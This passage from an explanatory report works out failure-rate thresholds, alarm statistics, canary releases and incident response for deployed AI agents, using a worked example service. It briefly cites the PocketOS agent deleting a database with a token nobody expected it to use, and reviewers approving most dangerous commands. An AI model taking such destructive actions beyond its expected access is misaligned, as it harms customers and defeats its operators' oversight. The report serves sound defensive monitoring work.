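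The unit also matters. The example service's irreversible failure rate is one in 10 million calls, and the FAA's limit for hazardous failures is one in 10 million flight hours. But the service makes about 42,000 calls an hour, so it has an irreversible failure about every 240 hours.

### Thresholds published for agents

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a test environment to live use. In its filing, Princeton University asks NIST for guidance that sets different requirements for different uses, as safety integrity levels do. A service agent that handles money would need higher scores than an internal research assistant. Neither document gives a threshold for a particular job.

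Both suggest that moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews the agent's output. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so an operator shouldn't relax a limit because of human review without measuring how often the reviewers catch errors.

Operators can already enforce limits with *Agent SRE*, an open-source toolkit that offers error budgets, cost limits and circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically. Anthropic's auto mode also stops an agent after repeatedly blocking its actions, but that rule applies to one session and doesn't set a failure rate for a whole service. None of these sources describes an operator that halts its agents at a stated rate of harm, so the example service's operator would have to justify its own figures.

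### A person, the previous system or a fixed ceiling

One possible standard is that the agent must do no worse than a person in the same job. Customers already bear that level of risk, and rejecting an agent that makes fewer harmful errors than the staff could increase total harm. The standard also matches how at least one tribunal has assigned responsibility. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay damages, as Rabanser and colleagues recount.

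However, few operators know how often their staff make mistakes. Even the FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Comparing total errors can also mislead. Suppose staff make one harmful error per 2,000 tasks, and one in 1,000 of those errors is irreversible. On the example service's 50,000 daily tasks, they would make 25 harmful errors, compared with the agent's ten. But the staff's errors would cost about $1,750 a day and the agent's about $2,500, because more of the agent's errors are irreversible. A faulty release can also make every copy of an agent repeat the same error, which is much less likely with a hundred employees.

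The operator could instead require each new version to do no worse than the previous one. This is easier to check because both versions can handle similar traffic at the same time, and the same graders can label their calls. But a bad first version sets a low standard, and small declines add up. If each release fails 10 percent more often than the last, a change too small to notice, the failure rate nearly doubles after seven releases. Also comparing each release with one fixed older version would reveal the decline.

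A fixed ceiling protects customers even if the staff or the previous version performed badly. If the ceiling is a number of failures per year, the failure rate per call must also fall as traffic grows. But any particular number is partly arbitrary, and a strict one may exclude an agent that is safer than the people it would replace. Compliance with a ceiling on very rare failures is also hard to verify.

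The three standards suit different decisions. Comparing an agent with staff can show whether using one makes sense, and comparing it with earlier versions can decide most releases. Irreversible harm needs a fixed ceiling, because neither comparison limits the worst case.

### How long a doubled rate stays hidden

As calculated earlier, the example service would rarely have 20 harmful calls in a day by chance. If the rate doubles, about half of all days reach 20. Irreversible failures take a hundred times longer to accumulate, as the table shows for independent failures:

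| Failure | Period | Expected number | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 day | 10 | 20 | 0.35% | 53% |
| Harmful | 3 days | 30 | 46 | 0.4% | 97% |
| Irreversible | 10 days | 1 | 5 | 0.4% | 5% |
| Irreversible | 30 days | 3 | 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Irreversible | 100 days | 10 | 20 | 0.35% | 53% |

A doubling in the rate of irreversible failures therefore takes more than three months to become as visible as a doubling in the rate of harmful failures is after one day. By then, the service would have had about ten extra irreversible failures. Larger increases show sooner, and a tenfold increase would set off the ten-day alarm 97 percent of the time. Failure rates also vary from week to week under the same model, so false alarms would be more common in practice than the table suggests.

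Better protection leaves fewer failures to count, so it takes longer to detect that the tolerable rate has been exceeded. At 2.5 irreversible failures a year, the operator would wait about four years to see ten. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends quarterly instead of monthly error budgets for service level objectives above 99.99 percent, but even a quarter here would usually contain at most one failure.

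Google's *Alerting on SLOs* measures how fast a service uses its budget. It suggests alerting an engineer immediately if the service uses 2 percent of a 30-day budget in one hour, and opening a ticket if it uses 10 percent in three days. With a budget of 350 harmful calls, those thresholds are seven in an hour and 35 in three days. The example service averages 0.4 harmful calls an hour, so the hourly rule would almost never give a false alarm. But even if nothing changed, the service would reach 35 in about one in five three-day periods, so 46 is a better threshold.

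### Near misses as early signals

A near miss is a call that would have done irreversible harm if a check, a delay or luck had not prevented it. Near misses are more common than failures, so operators can detect changes in their number sooner. Suppose an agent attempts five such calls a day and the checks stop 98 percent of them. On average, the operator sees 4.9 near misses a day and one irreversible failure every ten days. If the agent's attempts doubled, the operator would see the increase in near misses within days.

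But the count of near misses can also fall when the system becomes less safe. If a configuration error reduces the share of calls stopped from 98 to 90 percent, near misses fall from 4.9 to 4.5 a day while irreversible failures rise fivefold. The count also leaves out calls that bypass the checks. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with a token that nobody expected it to use, so a count of blocked deletions elsewhere would have given no warning.

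The operator can test the checks separately by sending them invented dangerous calls that can't take effect. With 100 such calls a day, the checks would normally miss two. If they started missing 10 percent, an alarm set to go off at seven misses in a day would have an 88 percent chance of going off on the first day. Google recommends artificial traffic for services with few requests, but warns that it covers only some kinds of request and can hide a fault that affects only real users.

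### From release to repair

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how to limit the harm from a bad release. Engineers give the new version, called the canary, a small share of traffic and compare it with the old version, which handles the rest. If the new version receives 5 percent of requests and fails on 20 percent of those, it adds 1 percentage point to the overall failure rate. Google advises against replacing the old version completely and comparing results before and after, because something else may have changed in the meantime.

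In the example service, a small canary can detect only large faults:

| Share of traffic | Calls per day | Expected harmful calls per day | Time until ten expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 days |
| 10% | 100,000 | 1 | 10 days |
| 50% | 500,000 | 5 | 2 days |

A fault that makes one call in 1,000 harmful would still show after a day at the 1 percent stage, because it would cause about ten harmful calls instead of 0.1. If the operator released the same fault to everyone, it would use up the monthly budget of 350 harmful calls in about eight hours. No stage lasts long enough to measure the rate of irreversible failures, so the operator has to set the limit on what each call can affect before the release starts.

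The operator can then respond in this order:

1. Release in stages. Give the new version 1 percent of traffic for a day, 10 percent for ten days and 50 percent for several more. Choose customers at random and test one change at a time.
2. Pause automatically. One confirmed irreversible failure stops that type of action throughout the service, and staff take over urgent cases. Software can also stop all changes when the grader flags 70 calls in an hour instead of the usual 42. That would happen by chance less than once a year, but it takes about 30 additional harmful calls an hour to reach 70. For smaller faults, the software needs other signals, such as duplicate refunds.
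3. Roll back. Restore the previous model, instructions, tool definitions and permissions together, since any of them could be the cause. If the failures continue, look for a change at the provider, in the data or in customers' requests. Restoring the old version doesn't reverse the damage, so staff also have to find the affected customers.
4. Narrow the permissions. Before restarting the paused action, remove any access that the task doesn't need and lower the caps on rows or payments.
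5. Review the incident. Replay the call to find its cause, and ask why each check failed to stop it. Thurgood's policy says explicitly that its purpose is not to punish teams, which matters because people who expect blame may not report near misses.
6. Add a new test. Turn the incident into a permanent test with different names, amounts and wordings, and run it before every release.

The number of repetitions needed in the new test depends on how often the original input caused the error. If the error occurred in 1.5 percent of runs, 200 clean runs after the repair give an upper bound of 1.5 percent on the new failure rate, which doesn't show any improvement. To show that the rate for that input has fallen to a tenth of what it was, the operator needs 2,000 clean runs.
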